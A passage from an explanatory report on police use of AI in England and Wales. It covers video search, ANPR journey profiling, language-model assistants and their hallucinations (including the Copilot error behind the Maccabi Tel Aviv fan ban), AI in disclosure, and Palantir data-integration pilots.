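Marsh expected faster search to change which crimes police investigate. According to McCaffrey, he said it would "lower the bar at which we're able to apply this to solve crime". For example, if someone stole a bicycle from a railway station during a 12-hour period, few forces would have an officer watch all 12 hours of video, but many might spend 20 minutes checking clips of people wheeling bicycles away. This would benefit victims of theft and vandalism, who often hear that police cannot spare the time.

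Carrying out more searches would use up some or all of the time saved. If each search takes 60 per cent less time but a force carries out three times as many, officers will spend 20 per cent more time on searches than before. That may be worthwhile if they solve more crimes, but the hours spent on extra searches would not be available for neighbourhood patrols.

It would also mean examining more people who have done nothing wrong. If 500 people an hour pass the station camera, the software will describe people walking past about 6,000 times to find one bicycle thief. An officer watching the footage would see the same people but forget nearly all of them. The software's index stays searchable for as long as the force keeps it, so another officer could use it to find out who met whom outside the station.

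The time it takes to watch video has so far limited this kind of use. In describing a local project that combines CCTV with facial recognition to find repeat offenders, the College of Policing noted that officers do not routinely have the capacity to search footage systematically for intelligence. AI removes much of that limit. Cumbria's system already searches both live and stored footage, and officers on patrol might soon be able to use it on their phones (Gibbons, *Cumbria's AI-enabled CCTV saving lives and thousands of police hours*).

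Facial recognition offers a precedent for extending a police tool from serious crimes to everyday use. Police had justified it by citing murders and sexual offences, but in the *Letter to police on AI-enabled facial recognition searches*, a minister encouraged forces to make routine searches "across the entire range of crimes", including shoplifting. The minister wanted the number of searches to double to more than 200,000 by May 2024.

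How intrusive AI video search is depends less on the seriousness of the crime than on how much footage police index, how long they keep the index and what else they may search it for. Searching one station's footage for a bicycle thief is a modest intrusion if the force deletes the index afterwards. Keeping a permanent index of everyone who passes a town's cameras is much more intrusive, even if officers use it to solve the same thefts.

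### Searching car journeys for suspicious patterns

Number-plate records need little of this processing because each one already contains a registration number, a place and a time. Britain has more than 12,000 fixed police cameras for automatic number-plate recognition (ANPR) and nearly 1,900 mobile ones, which record over 100 million vehicle locations a day. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in November 2026 on an AI tool that searches such records for suspicious journeys. *Police given AI tech to track 'suspicious' car journeys*, a joint investigation by Wilding and Hymas for Liberty Investigates and *The Telegraph*, had already described the tool.

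The tool, called "find and profile", looks for vehicles that may belong to county lines gangs, which move drugs from cities to smaller towns. The North West's regional organised crime unit tried it first, with Home Office funding, and three of the nine regional units in England and Wales later had it. The British company Faculty helped develop it.

Police can already search ANPR records, usually starting with a registration number. The College of Policing's *Automatic number plate recognition (ANPR)* advises investigators that the records may help even when they know nothing about the vehicle in advance.

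| Type of search | What police start with | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Known vehicle | A registration number | Where and when cameras recorded it |
| Unknown vehicle near a crime | A place and a time | A list of vehicles recorded there |
| Pattern search | A type of journey | Vehicles whose movements resemble it |

In the first two searches, police have a crime or a suspect before they look at anyone's movements. In a pattern search, the software examines the journeys of many drivers whom nobody suspects, and police identify suspects from the results. This is closer to person-based prediction than to a search for a robber in a red jacket. The Met's comparison of V100 suspects' journeys with unsolved sexual offences falls between the two, because police know who the men are but not whether they were involved in those crimes.

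The published accounts do not explain how "find and profile" recognises a suspicious journey. Developers might train such a model on the movements of convicted dealers' cars, such as repeated trips between a city and a seaside town with only a short stay at the far end. But a courier, a carer or a separated parent could easily make the same kind of trips. Software that wrongly flagged only one in every thousand innocent drivers would still flag 1,000 for every million it examined.

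*Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a woman from Virginia who said an officer stopped her on a road trip in 2025. He first told her that she had spent too long in the left lane, then that a scan of her number plate had shown "suspicious travel patterns". This is her own account, which the American Civil Liberties Union published, and the system involved was different from the British one. A driver in her position would find it hard to prove the software wrong, because it had not connected her with any particular crime.

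The police describe the British project as small and exploratory. Chief Constable Chris Todd, who chairs the police chiefs' data and analytics board, told Wilding and Hymas that it used "a very small subset" of ANPR data, was not connected to the national ANPR service and had an ethics panel. In their data protection assessment, the chiefs acknowledged that it might collect millions of registration numbers. Both can be true, because 1 per cent of the cameras' daily records would be a million.

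According to documents Wilding and Hymas obtained, there are plans to roll the tool out nationally, and it could be used for "different crime types". Todd confirmed that police might consider other crimes if the pilot succeeded. To judge whether it has, they would need to know what share of the flagged vehicles were carrying drugs, and whether that was higher than the share officers achieve with ordinary intelligence. Neither Todd nor the Home Office gave such a figure.

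## What do AI assistants for officers do, and where do they fail?

AI assistants answer officers' questions about law and procedure, transcribe calls and interviews, and draft documents. Many use a large language model, an AI system trained on text to generate answers, summaries and drafts. The assistants probably save time on routine paperwork, but the government's claim that AI will free 6 million police hours a year is a projection. The models sometimes produce false statements that read as convincingly as true ones, and police included one in their case for banning football supporters from a match.

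### How an assistant answers a question

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. It has no built-in step for checking whether a sentence is true, so it can invent a law, a quotation or an event. These errors are called hallucinations. Developers can make them rarer by having the model work from approved documents, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

Suppose an officer arrives at a house where two partners accuse each other of assault, and she types a question about counter-allegations. The software has already divided its library into short passages and converted each one into a list of numbers, much as video search does with pictures. It converts her question in the same way and picks the passages with the most similar numbers. It then sends the question and the passages to the language model and instructs it to answer only from the passages. The model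 drafts an answer, the software adds links to the passages, and the officer checks the result.

Each step can go wrong. The search may pick guidance on a different offence or an out-of-date policy. The model may turn "should consider" into "must", or fill a gap with something from its training. The links help the officer check the answer's contents, but they don't reveal omissions. If the search misses a second document with an exception to the rule, she can follow the link, confirm that the answer matches the first document, and still get the law wrong.

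### Greater Manchester's assistant

The assistant that Marsh described for domestic violence calls is the College of Policing Assistant (CoPA). Greater Manchester Police (2026) said in reply to a freedom of information request that it also covers crime recording, investigations and administration. The College developed it using an OpenAI model on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The force said in a second reply that the trial began in Rochdale on 14 July 2025 and in Tameside on 8 December.

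Officers can ask the assistant how to handle counter-allegations, prepare to interview a suspect or apply for a court order. McCaffrey quoted a claim that getting an application right could "make the difference between life or death". If so, a wrong answer about an application could put someone's life at risk.

CoPA's library contains guidance from the College, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the police chiefs' council and the government's website, along with the force's own policies. The force's IT staff update it regularly. Each answer links to the full policy, and officers are responsible for checking the answer. Greater Manchester Police said that CoPA will not answer if it finds nothing in the library. This is an important safeguard, but the force needs to test it, because a search can return a relevant-looking passage that does not answer the question.

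There are no published results from such a test. In April 2026 the force said it held no reports on the accuracy, reliability or bias of its AI systems. In May it said it held no data protection impact assessment for generative AI, had not separately audited these tools, and kept no central record of their errors. The College may hold some of this information, since it built CoPA.

The College of Policing's *Evaluation of AI assistants for policing* sets out a study of CoPA in Greater Manchester and the British Transport Police. The researchers plan to compare its accuracy with that of other assistants, measure its costs and benefits, and look for effects on police work. The College has not published results on the project's page. A useful accuracy test would include questions with no answer in the library, to measure how often CoPA gives a made-up answer.

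It is also unclear how much officers may tell CoPA about a case. The force's AI policy of March 2025 bans staff from entering personal or evidential information into "any AI tool". But the policy's stated aim is to control tools other than Microsoft Copilot and Azure OpenAI, and CoPA runs on Azure OpenAI, so the ban may not cover it. If it does, an officer can ask about counter-allegations in general but can't describe the two people in front of her. She then has to work out how the guidance applies to the case herself, which is often the hardest part.

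Humberside Police tested a similar assistant called Cecil. An officer could type "I've arrived at a road traffic accident" and receive guidance within seconds, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *Humberside Police and Coeus Software publish innovative AI trial results*. Officers rated its accuracy 4.6 out of 5 on average. This is encouraging, but the rating may partly reflect how convincing the answers were, because an officer who needs to ask a question often cannot tell whether the answer is right.

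UKTN's *Yorkshire police force declares successful AI trial results* (2025) reported that the estimate of the time Cecil could save assumed officers would use it for every procedural question. There is a case for such a tool even without that estimate. UKTN also reported that 35 per cent of officers had under five years' service, up from 14 per cent in 2016, so fewer have an experienced colleague to ask.

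### Control rooms and chatbots

Humberside Police tried an AI assistant in its control room during live domestic abuse calls, according to UKAuthority's *Humberside Police tests AI for domestic abuse calls*. It transcribed the call, searched police records for relevant background and flagged risks to the call handler. The search may be the most valuable part, because a handler calming a frightened caller has little time to look up earlier incidents at the address.

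West Yorkshire Police has tested software that extracts intelligence from calls. The NPCC's *AI to unlock intelligence from control room calls* quotes a supporter of the project who called the early results "encouraging" and an assistant chief constable who said it was still in its early stages.

An officer can check CoPA's answer against the policy, but a member of the public who reports harassment through a police chatbot may not know that the software has wrongly treated the report as non-urgent. A force that uses such a chatbot should therefore have staff review a sample of the messages the chatbot sorted as non-urgent. Greater Manchester Police said in April 2026 that it did not use chatbots for public enquiries.

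### Transcripts and witness statements

Transcription is one of the safer uses of AI because the transcript can be checked against the original recording, but checking takes time. A 30-minute interview at 150 words a minute contains 4,500 words, so software that gets 98 per cent of them right makes about 90 mistakes. Most will be harmless, but changing "he didn't hit me" to "he did hit me" reverses the evidence.

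Turning an interview into a witness statement is riskier, because the software also has to choose what to include and how to word it. Hertfordshire Constabulary tested a tool that produced statements from video interviews with victims of domestic abuse. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that the first version's statements were less readable than those officers wrote, and that some contained hallucinations. The developers were working on a second version.

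A witness can correct a statement before signing it, but someone who has just been attacked may not notice that the software has added a detail or made a hesitant account sound certain. If they sign it and then give a different account in court, the defence can use the difference to question their honesty.

Greater Manchester Police is examining a related use with another force. The software would pick out the main evidential points from a suspect's interview for an officer, who would assess the level of risk. If the software leaves out a threat the suspect made, the officer may rate him as less dangerous than he is.

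### Disclosure and case files

The prosecution must disclose to the defence any material that might reasonably weaken its case or help the defendant. Investigators first have to find and describe the relevant material. According to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, they now do this for every potentially relevant file, under guidance introduced in 1996, and the average fraud case has over 4 million documents. One officer spending a minute on each document would need about 37 years to read them all.

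On 14 July 2026 the Home Office accepted the main recommendations of an independent review by the barrister Jonathan Fisher, including a change in the law to let AI help review this material. It also announced a national forum of police, prosecutors, judges and officials to oversee the technology.

Suppose 100 of the 4 million documents would help the defence, and software selects 100,000 documents for officers to read, including 95 of those 100. The officers find nearly all the helpful documents by reading only 2.5 per cent of the material, but the other five are among the 3.9 million documents that nobody reads. If officers then check 10,000 of the unread documents at random, the chance of finding at least one of the five is about 1.3 per cent. Finding none in the sample would show that the software rarely misses helpful documents, but wouldn't rule out that it had missed some.

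Officers reading by hand would miss documents too, so forces should compare the two methods on closed cases, as with video search.

Summaries can also keep evidence from the defence. If software summarises a long exchange of messages as "discussion of rent" and leaves out the line that supports the defendant's alibi, the defence may never ask to see the messages. PoliceAI will test automatic summaries, among other tools, in up to ten forces in 2026–27. No results from these pilots appear to be public yet, although in July the government still planned to extend the tools to every force in 2027.

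### The claim of 6 million hours

The Home Office's figure of 6 million hours a year is a projection, calculated in a white paper footnote using the average number of hours that pilots had saved per pound. Officials did not publish that average, but the spending plans imply a rough figure. Spending of £115 million over three years is about £38 million a year, so freeing 6 million hours a year would mean saving about one hour for every £6.40 spent.

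That is cheap compared with an officer's time, which costs several times as much. The Home Office also makes a bolder estimate, that robotic process automation can do the work of ten officers for the cost of one. The larger uncertainty is whether the average will hold, since forces probably started with the tasks that were easiest to automate, and later spending may save less per pound.

The conversion of hours into staff is reasonable. Dividing 6 million hours a year among 3,000 staff gives 2,000 hours each. Elsewhere in the white paper, officials assume that staff work 20 seven-and-a-half-hour shifts a month, or 1,800 hours a year, which would give about 3,300 staff.

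But it is misleading to call this 3,000 extra officers. England and Wales have about 146,000 police officers, so the saving averages about 47 minutes a week each. A force would have to reorganise shifts or move people between jobs to turn that time into more neighbourhood officers. The Home Office acknowledges in the footnote that chief constables will decide how to use the time.

| Hours | What they cover | Basis |
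|---|---|---|
| 6 million a year | AI in all forces | Projected from planned spending |
| 990,000 a year | Video and audio redaction in all forces | Projected from a comparison in several forces |
| 532,000 in 2022–23 | Disclosure and case files that the CPS later judged needed no further action | Estimate of time spent, not saved |
| Over 33,000 in total | One transcription tool | Estimated from use so far |

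The last figure comes from the Tackling Organised Exploitation Programme, which provides software to investigators. It is the closest of the four to a measured saving, but it is still an estimate, and the Home Office does not explain how the programme calculated it. The estimate equals about 18 years of one officer's work, and the projected saving for a single year is more than 180 times as large.

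This shows how far the government is extrapolating, but it doesn't prove the projection wrong, because one specialist programme is much smaller than 43 forces using many tools. The deadline has also become later, or at least clearer. In January the Home Office linked the 6 million hours to PoliceAI's first-year work, but in July it expected the saving "by 2028".

### The match that never happened

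West Midlands Police made the best-known British error with a language model. Before Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025, the police classified the match as high risk and recommended banning the visiting supporters. Mahmood explained in Westminster Brief's *West Midlands Police* that a safety advisory group acted on this recommendation, and Birmingham City Council made the decision on the group's advice.

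The Home Secretary asked the police inspectorate to examine the force's intelligence. The chief inspector, Sir Andy Cooke, replied in a letter on 14 January 2026. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) describes the letter as an update on a wider inspection. Cooke found eight inaccuracies in the force's advice, according to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). One was a reference to a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place.

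Earlier that month, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told MPs that the error came from a Google search and denied that the force had used AI. On the day of Cooke's letter, he apologised and told them it came from Microsoft Copilot, a general AI assistant.

Police Professional reported more detail from the full inspection in September, in *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate*. Guildford had also told the inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare its written risk report, but another interviewee told them plainly that the false match came from a Copilot search.

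AI was only part of the problem. Cooke blamed confirmation bias, which Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* describes as a tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs. The force had also greatly exaggerated the trouble around Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam and the number of Dutch officers deployed. Cooke did not find that antisemitism had motivated the force, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026).

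Parliament's Home Affairs Committee later found that Copilot had played a larger role than producing the one false match. Harris (2026) reported in *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* that the committee had seen confidential evidence about the source of other key claims. LBC reported that the committee concluded the force had failed to carry out "even basic due diligence".

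Mahmood said she had no confidence in Guildford, and the affair forced him out. The council might still have excluded the supporters if the police had never used Copilot, because the force's case also relied on its account of Amsterdam. But Copilot's invented claim, which anyone could have checked against a fixture list, reached the people making the decision. A tool limited to approved police documents, like CoPA, might have avoided the invention, but only by declining to answer, because police guidance does not list West Ham's opponents.

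### The Derbyshire investigations

The allegations in Derbyshire concern possible deliberate misuse. In June 2026 Derbyshire Constabulary said it was investigating an officer for perverting the course of justice, over the alleged use of AI to "create evidential material in a number of cases". The force had taken the officer off frontline duties but made no arrests (Police Professional, *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence*, 2026). The CPS was contacting defence teams and courts that the officer's conduct might have affected (Murphy-Johns, *Police officer being investigated ‘for using AI to create evidential material’*, 2026).

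By late August the force had suspended the detective. Several rape convictions were under review because of allegations that the detective had told a chatbot to write case paperwork in ways meant to influence charging decisions. No one had been charged, according to Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026), an article by the computing lecturer Simon Thorne. The allegations remain unproven, and a review does not mean the convictions were wrong.

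The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police complaints watchdog, is also investigating a senior Derbyshire detective for alleged gross misconduct. The detective allegedly used Copilot to assess risk, form policy decisions and justify decisions in criminal investigations, and entered sensitive case details into it. The force referred the matter on 23 June, and the IOPC had made no finding by 23 October, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026).

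The two investigations appear to concern different people, but this is based on a weak source, 0dev's brief online summary *Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records*.

If the allegations are true, human review would not have helped, because the person responsible for checking the output was the one misusing the tool. A false justification is also harder to detect than an invented football match. Investigators record their reasons so that others can later see why they acted. If software wrote those reasons afterwards, the record may be fluent and legally correct but unrelated to what the detective thought.

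### Why checking fails

Forces rely on officers to catch the software's mistakes. This is hard because people often judge a text by how well it reads. An officer's rushed notes may have gaps and crossings-out that show where she was unsure, but a language model writes false sentences in the same confident style as true ones. Readers have even less reason to question a false sentence when it supports what they already believe, as the claim about the West Ham match did.

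Accurate tools can also make people careless. Suppose an assistant gives a wrong answer once in 50 times, and each of 1,000 officers asks it five questions a shift. Together they will receive about 100 wrong answers a shift, but each officer will receive only about one every ten shifts. After weeks of checking and finding nothing, many will check less. If officers check only one answer in five, about 80 of those 100 wrong answers will go unchecked.

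Asking the software to explain its answer does not solve this. Thorne points out that the explanation may be newly generated text, not a reliable record of how the software reached its answer. The officer still has to check the evidence, which takes up some of the time saved. If writing a case summary by hand takes an hour, an officer who only reads an AI draft, in ten minutes, saves 50 minutes, but one who checks every statement in it against the evidence, in 40 minutes, saves only 20. Estimates of hours saved should assume that officers check every statement.

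The British Transport Police developed an AI agent that helps sergeants review officers' written reasons for a stop and search. The College of Policing's *Evaluation of AI enhanced supervision of stop and search* lists six pilot forces, including Derbyshire. Officers still have to write the reasons themselves, so the software cannot invent them. However, a busy sergeant might stop reading the ones it does not flag.

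### Training and controls

Rules alone have not been enough. Derbyshire approved Copilot in May 2025 on condition that officers did not enter operational, sensitive or personal data. The IOPC is examining how the detective used it between then and June 2026. If the allegations are true, the detective may have broken the condition for more than a year before the force noticed.

In August 2026 Alex Murray, the head of PoliceAI, told forces to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements, until they had properly assessed the systems. On 25 August the College of Policing and PoliceAI released a Copilot course for police officers and staff across England and Wales. *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (College of Policing, 2026) summarises the course's principle as "Use. Check. Own." Users must consider an answer's source,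 sense and likely impact, and they remain accountable for it. They must not use Copilot for evidential material without specific approval.

The course takes about ten minutes, which is enough to explain the rules but probably not to teach officers to spot a missing exception in a legal answer. It is still an improvement for forces such as Greater Manchester, which made Copilot Chat available in July 2025 but had no specific AI training in May 2026.

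Forces could also test how well officers check summaries by putting known errors into practice ones and counting how many officers find them, with and without time pressure. Thorne lists questions a defence lawyer might ask in a real case, including what information the officer gave the software, what it produced and what the officer changed. A force can answer these only if it keeps the instructions and drafts as well as the final document.

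## How will police data be joined up to feed these tools?

The government plans a national service that will let police forces search and analyse one another's records, and several forces are already testing regional versions with software from Palantir, an American data analytics company. Joined records can show that one man is a suspect in three counties, but they can also lead one force to base decisions on another's mistakes. There appear to be no published figures on how often this happens.

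### Why forces want joined records

The Home Office describes police data as fragmented across 43 forces, which record it in different formats. Even within one force, officers may have to log in to several systems to find all the force's records on one person. The Met has 2,200 datasets in more than 600 systems, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK*.

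A national V1000 would run into this problem immediately. If one woman in Kent and another in Sussex each accused the same man of rape, each force would hold only one report. Neither would rank him, because the V100's rule requires two. If the reports were combined, he would rank far above most suspects.

The best-known British example of a missed link is the case of Ian Huntley, a school caretaker who murdered two ten-year-old girls in Soham, Cambridgeshire, in 2002. Humberside Police had dealt with several allegations of sexual offences against him in the 1990s. None led to a conviction, and Cambridgeshire Police's vetting check did not find them. Sir Michael Bichard's public inquiry criticised Humberside for keeping poor intelligence records, and Cambridgeshire for searching the Police National Computer under Nixon, another surname he used, but not under Huntley.

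The case strongly supports sharing even unproven allegations, although linking computer systems would not have supplied intelligence that Humberside had failed to keep. The inquiry led to the Police National Database, through which forces have shared intelligence since 2011. Under the new plans, software would also look for links that no officer had thought to search for.

### The white paper's four measures

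| Measure | What the Home Office plans |
|---|---|
| National Data Integration and Exploitation Service | Buy technology to connect data nationally, and help forces connect their own systems |
| Mandatory standards | Make every force collect and record data in consistent ways |
| A single decision-maker | Give one person or body authority over key national datasets, such as the Police National Computer |
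| Required sharing | Make every force supply data to designated national datasets, and remove unnecessary barriers to sharing with other partners |

The standards would include compulsory recording of ethnicity in cases of group-based child sexual exploitation, as Baroness Casey recommended in her national audit. The Home Office expects the integration service and the decision-maker to sit within the National Police Service, which does not exist yet. According to Statewatch's *UK hands millions to BAE Systems for police data plans*, the policing minister most recently said that the government would introduce the necessary bill later in the parliamentary session.

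Work on the integration service has started. The Home Office paid a subsidiary of the arms company BAE Systems nearly £1.3 million for designs to connect data across policing and with other agencies. The police chiefs' council is developing the service. Computer Weekly reported that it would include a "police data factory" with data from more than 50 law enforcement agencies, the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice. The council says the two departments will not see operational data or intelligence.

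A tender notice put the cost at between £75 million and £250 million over five years. The lower figure equals PoliceAI's total three-year budget. The council had not announced a supplier by July 2026, but planning documents list Palantir's software among the preferred options.

Kate Fisher-Stevens, who directs the work, said the aim was to make sure police can bring data together when necessary, "not to create a single national platform" or to collect more data. Keeping data in separate systems helps security, since one huge database is an attractive target. But it makes little difference to someone with an inaccurate record if officers everywhere can find that record in one search.

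Design proposals also include a link to the identification numbers that the Department for Education is piloting for child safeguarding. Computer Weekly asked whether this could give police data on every schoolchild. The council referred the question to the Home Office, which did not answer it.

### The Palantir platforms

Palantir's main product for this work, Foundry, connects an organisation's existing databases and displays their contents together. Bedfordshire Police used it to build a platform called Nectar. By August 2026, six forces had processed data with Palantir software and spent £7.8 million on it since 2023, according to *Palantir* (Colbert and Chowdhury, 2026).

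| Force | Reported use |
|---|---|
| Bedfordshire and Hertfordshire | Nectar pilot; Bedfordshire has spent at least £2.9 million |
| Cambridgeshire | Two-month safeguarding pilot in 2025, for £11,998 |
| Leicestershire, for the East Midlands | Nectar pilot with data from five forces, for £800,000 |
| Lancashire | "Proof of concept" contract from March 2025, for £860,420 |
| Metropolitan Police | Pilot to detect misconduct by its own staff |

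Accounts conflict over Cambridgeshire's role. Computer Weekly reported that the force could use Nectar through Bedfordshire, while Cambridgeshire told Colbert and Chowdhury that it had not decided whether to use Palantir more widely.

Many more forces supply records than hold contracts. One of Nectar's sources is Athena, a system shared by nine forces, including Kent and West Mercia. A report to Essex Police can therefore reach Nectar, although Essex is not one of the six forces.

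#### What an investigator sees

Nectar gives officers a "single, unified view" of records they would otherwise gather by hand. Wilding and Milmo report in *UK police working with controversial tech giant Palantir on real-time surveillance network* that Nectar combines crime records with intelligence and financial information to build profiles of individuals. The police's regional organised crime network, ROCU, announced in July 2025 that the East Midlands version can also summarise and translate documents.

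Other parts of Nectar use data extracted from phones. One application, Project Retrace, maps the places a person has visited. Bedfordshire Police would not tell Computer Weekly whether the locations come from apps, internet addresses or phone masts. Investigators need to know the source because an app may place a phone within a few metres, while an internet address may only indicate the town.

Police have also developed their own tool for phone data, Prometheus, which compares the contents of seized devices with intelligence records. Five forces use it, mainly to investigate child sexual abuse. The police chiefs' council will not name the five forces. It plans to offer the tool to every force and use it for a far wider range of offences.

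Nectar has access to 11 types of especially sensitive data, including race, health, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, sexual orientation and sex life. The records cover victims, witnesses and children as well as suspects. Although police and Palantir stress that the software only uses information the police already hold, it could combine records that nobody may have read together before, such as a rape victim's medical history held by one team and an old report about her drinking held by another.

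Baroness Newlove, then the Victims' Commissioner, feared that police would use such data to "unnecessarily profile victims and scrutinise their credibility". In *Rape victims could have health data and sexual history trawled*, Wilding, Clugston and Milmo report Bedfordshire's reply that it was not yet using Nectar for criminal investigations. Computer Weekly has since described a Nectar application for a national operation against organised crime from the Western Balkans.

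Palantir denies that police use Nectar for prediction. Bedfordshire's impact assessment refers to profiles of people "about to commit a criminal offence", but this is weak evidence against the denial because the Data Protection Act 2018 uses almost the same words for a standard category of suspect. However, a person-based prediction tool would need this kind of joined profile as its input.

#### Reported benefits

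Police first used Nectar for Clare's Law, which lets people learn from the police whether a partner has a history of violence. Palantir told Wilding and colleagues that the software had cut the time for these checks by 85 per cent and could double the number of people police warn. Bedfordshire later said that disclosures about domestic violence had trebled.

These are serious benefits if the figures are right, because a woman who waits weeks for an answer may be living with the man she asked about. However, the figures come from the supplier and the force, with no published method. Palantir also said the software found more than 120 young people at risk of abuse or exploitation in eight days. It did not say how many of them social workers already knew about. In Bristol, social workers already knew about most of the highest-scoring children.

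Better evidence may stay secret because the East Midlands unit, which will compare the software with traditional methods, intends to keep the operational benefits confidential. Accenture, a consultancy with a global partnership with Palantir, is auditing part of the Bedfordshire pilot. Bedfordshire did not answer when Computer Weekly asked about a conflict of interest, but said it was also evaluating the project itself.

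### How an allegation travels

Suppose a woman in Luton tells police that her former partner, David Smith, phoned and threatened to kill her. An officer enters his name, date of birth and address in a crime report on Athena. There is no recording of the call, so police take no further action. They rightly keep the report, because a second woman may later say the same about him.

Many records of this kind never lead to a charge. Athena held more than 1,000 records in 2025 on people police had not charged, according to disclosures to Computer Weekly. That figure probably covers only some of the people concerned, because it is surprisingly low for nine forces when only 3 to 4 per cent of rape complaints lead to a charge or summons.

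To build a profile of someone, the software must identify which records belong to that person. A typical method compares names, dates of birth, addresses and phone numbers, and links two records if enough of these match. Forces already automate some of this work, and the Home Office lists combining entries about the same person as a use of robotic process automation.

Matching becomes harder as the records cover more people. Suppose one person in 5,000 is called David Smith, and the David Smiths' dates of birth are spread evenly over 20,000 days, or about 55 years.

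| | One county | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 700,000 | 60 million |
| People called David Smith | 140 | 12,000 |
| Others expected to share his date of birth | 0.007 | 0.6 |

The chance that a man named David Smith shares his date of birth with another David Smith is under 1 per cent in Bedfordshire but about 45 per cent nationally. Not every David Smith will have a police record, so the real risk of confusing two of them is lower, but it still rises steeply with the size of the system. A rule that links records by name and date of birth could therefore work well in Bedfordshire but link the wrong men nationally. Also requiring the same address would fail to link the records of a man who had moved house.

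If the software mistakenly links the Luton report to another David Smith's conviction for assault, the profile shows a violent man who has threatened to kill. Officers may treat him as dangerous when they next stop his car. The other man's new partner could also be told under Clare's Law about a threat he never made.

The woman works in Hertfordshire, so she might also report the call to Hertfordshire Police. If one force records the date of the call and the other records the date she reported it, the man's profile will show two threats instead of one. A national list that used the V100's rule could then include him based on a single phone call. The Met checks for duplicates among the men who reach its top 100, but a national team would have to spot duplicates in reports from 43 forces.

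Phone records might later show that somebody else made the call. Bedfordshire would then correct its report, and Nectar would pick up the correction when it next read Athena. But an officer in another force might already have copied an AI summary of the profile into an intelligence report. That report would be a separate record, and nobody would correct it unless they knew it existed.

Copies of the same information can also look like corroboration. A crime report, an intelligence report and a summary may all come from one call. A model that counts intelligence reports, as Durham's did, could treat each new one as a further warning. Each entry therefore needs a visible source, date and outcome, and officers must be able to undo a wrong link. A joined system with those features could improve the records, because conflicting dates of birth, for example, are easier to notice side by side.

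### Typing errors and old computers

The Police National Computer dates from 1974. Its replacement was due in 2020 but was still not in operation in early 2026, according to RUSI's *Police.AI*. By 2021 the Home Office's costs for the replacement had risen by 68 per cent to £1.1 billion.

RUSI nevertheless argues that poor data entry may limit AI tools more than old computers do. Many complaints about police databases are really about their contents. If officers record incidents selectively, leave fields blank or enter the wrong details, a model trained on those records will learn false patterns. RUSI thinks the danger is greatest for predictive tools, and wants the Home Office to redesign crime recording to suit later analysis and to train staff accordingly.

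RUSI gives no measurements that compare the two problems, but the West Midlands research on robberies supports its view, because a new computer would store the wrong street just as an old one would. Old systems do cause some of the typing errors, though. An officer who has to enter a name in four systems has four chances to misspell it, and better software could reject an impossible date of birth or suggest an existing record.

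RUSI also sees a conflict with the government's promise to cut paperwork, because the Home Office wants to remove bureaucracy around crime recording standards while imposing new data standards. The Home Office could do both by dropping information that nobody uses. But if officers save time by writing less about each incident, researchers such as those in Cheshire and Merseyside would have fewer details from which to predict danger.

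### The Met's Palantir pilot

The Met is running a Palantir pilot that analyses data about its own officers and staff. It also planned a separate £50 million contract with Palantir to automate intelligence analysis in criminal investigations, but the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime (MOPAC), which oversees the force, blocked it in May 2026.

The pilot followed a BBC documentary about misconduct in the Met. Matt Jukes, the deputy commissioner, wrote to MOPAC that the force had "tried and failed on several occasions" to join up its workforce data, and named Bedfordshire Police among those who had recommended Palantir (Jukes, 2026). The contract began in October 2025 and cost £489,999, just below the £500,000 at which the mayor's office would have had to scrutinise it.

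#### What the impact assessment discloses

Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* describes the force's 34-page data protection impact assessment. The pilot covers more than 50,000 current employees and some former ones, and draws on 90 data sources, including sickness and complaints records. The Met acknowledged that the processing was high-risk, used data for new purposes, and involved giving Palantir additional data to support broader insights.

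The Met also acknowledged that some safeguards were unfinished. It had only partly set up automated access controls and had not yet begun logging who looked at the data. It had not documented how data moved and changed within the system, which it would need to do to trace a wrong entry back to its source. According to Colbert and Chowdhury, it was still developing criteria for assessing accuracy and minimising bias.

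The force decided it did not need to consult the staff concerned. Its data protection officer recommended telling them about the project, but that advice is dated 31 March 2026, more than three months after their data began entering Palantir's system.

#### What it leaves out

The Met wrote that alternatives were "not viable" but did not name any supplier or explain how it had compared them. The assessment also does not specify what will happen to the data after the trial. The data protection officer asked whether Palantir would delete the data, keep them or use them to train its own models. The Met declined to answer Computer Weekly's questions on these points.

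#### Results and latest status

The Met said the software had helped identify hundreds of potential breaches of conduct rules within a week of the rollout. Police arrested two officers, assessed 98 for misconduct and sent prevention notices to 500 over abuse of the duty-rostering system. These results suggest that joining data can help police find misconduct they would miss if the systems were separate. But the force had spent months loading data before the rollout, and in mid-March it still had no version ready to test. It has not published how many of the people flagged had done nothing wrong.

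MOPAC blocked the larger contract because the Met had seriously considered only one supplier, a "clear and serious breach" of procurement rules, according to the London Assembly's *Questions over “clear and serious breach” of procurement rules* (2026). MOPAC also found that the force had not shown value for money. In June it let the Met extend the staff pilot for 12 months while the force held an open competition, as Police Professional's *MOPAC grants MPS a 12-month extension to Palantir pilot* (2026) reported. The extension cost £1.9 million.

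Palantir sued, alleging that the mayor, Sir Sadiq Khan, had made a political decision. His spokesperson had referred to firms that act "contrary to London's values". Prinsley (2026) reports in *Sadiq Khan backs down from comments about Palantir’s ‘values’* that the two sides settled on 14 October. MOPAC said that the company's values had played no part in its decision, and that Palantir was free to compete for the work.

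On 2 December 2026 Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir UK, told a London Assembly committee that the pilot was still running and focused on "integrity problems within the Met" (Jaffer, 2026, *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns*). The extension should last until about mid-2027.

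## What rules and checks apply?

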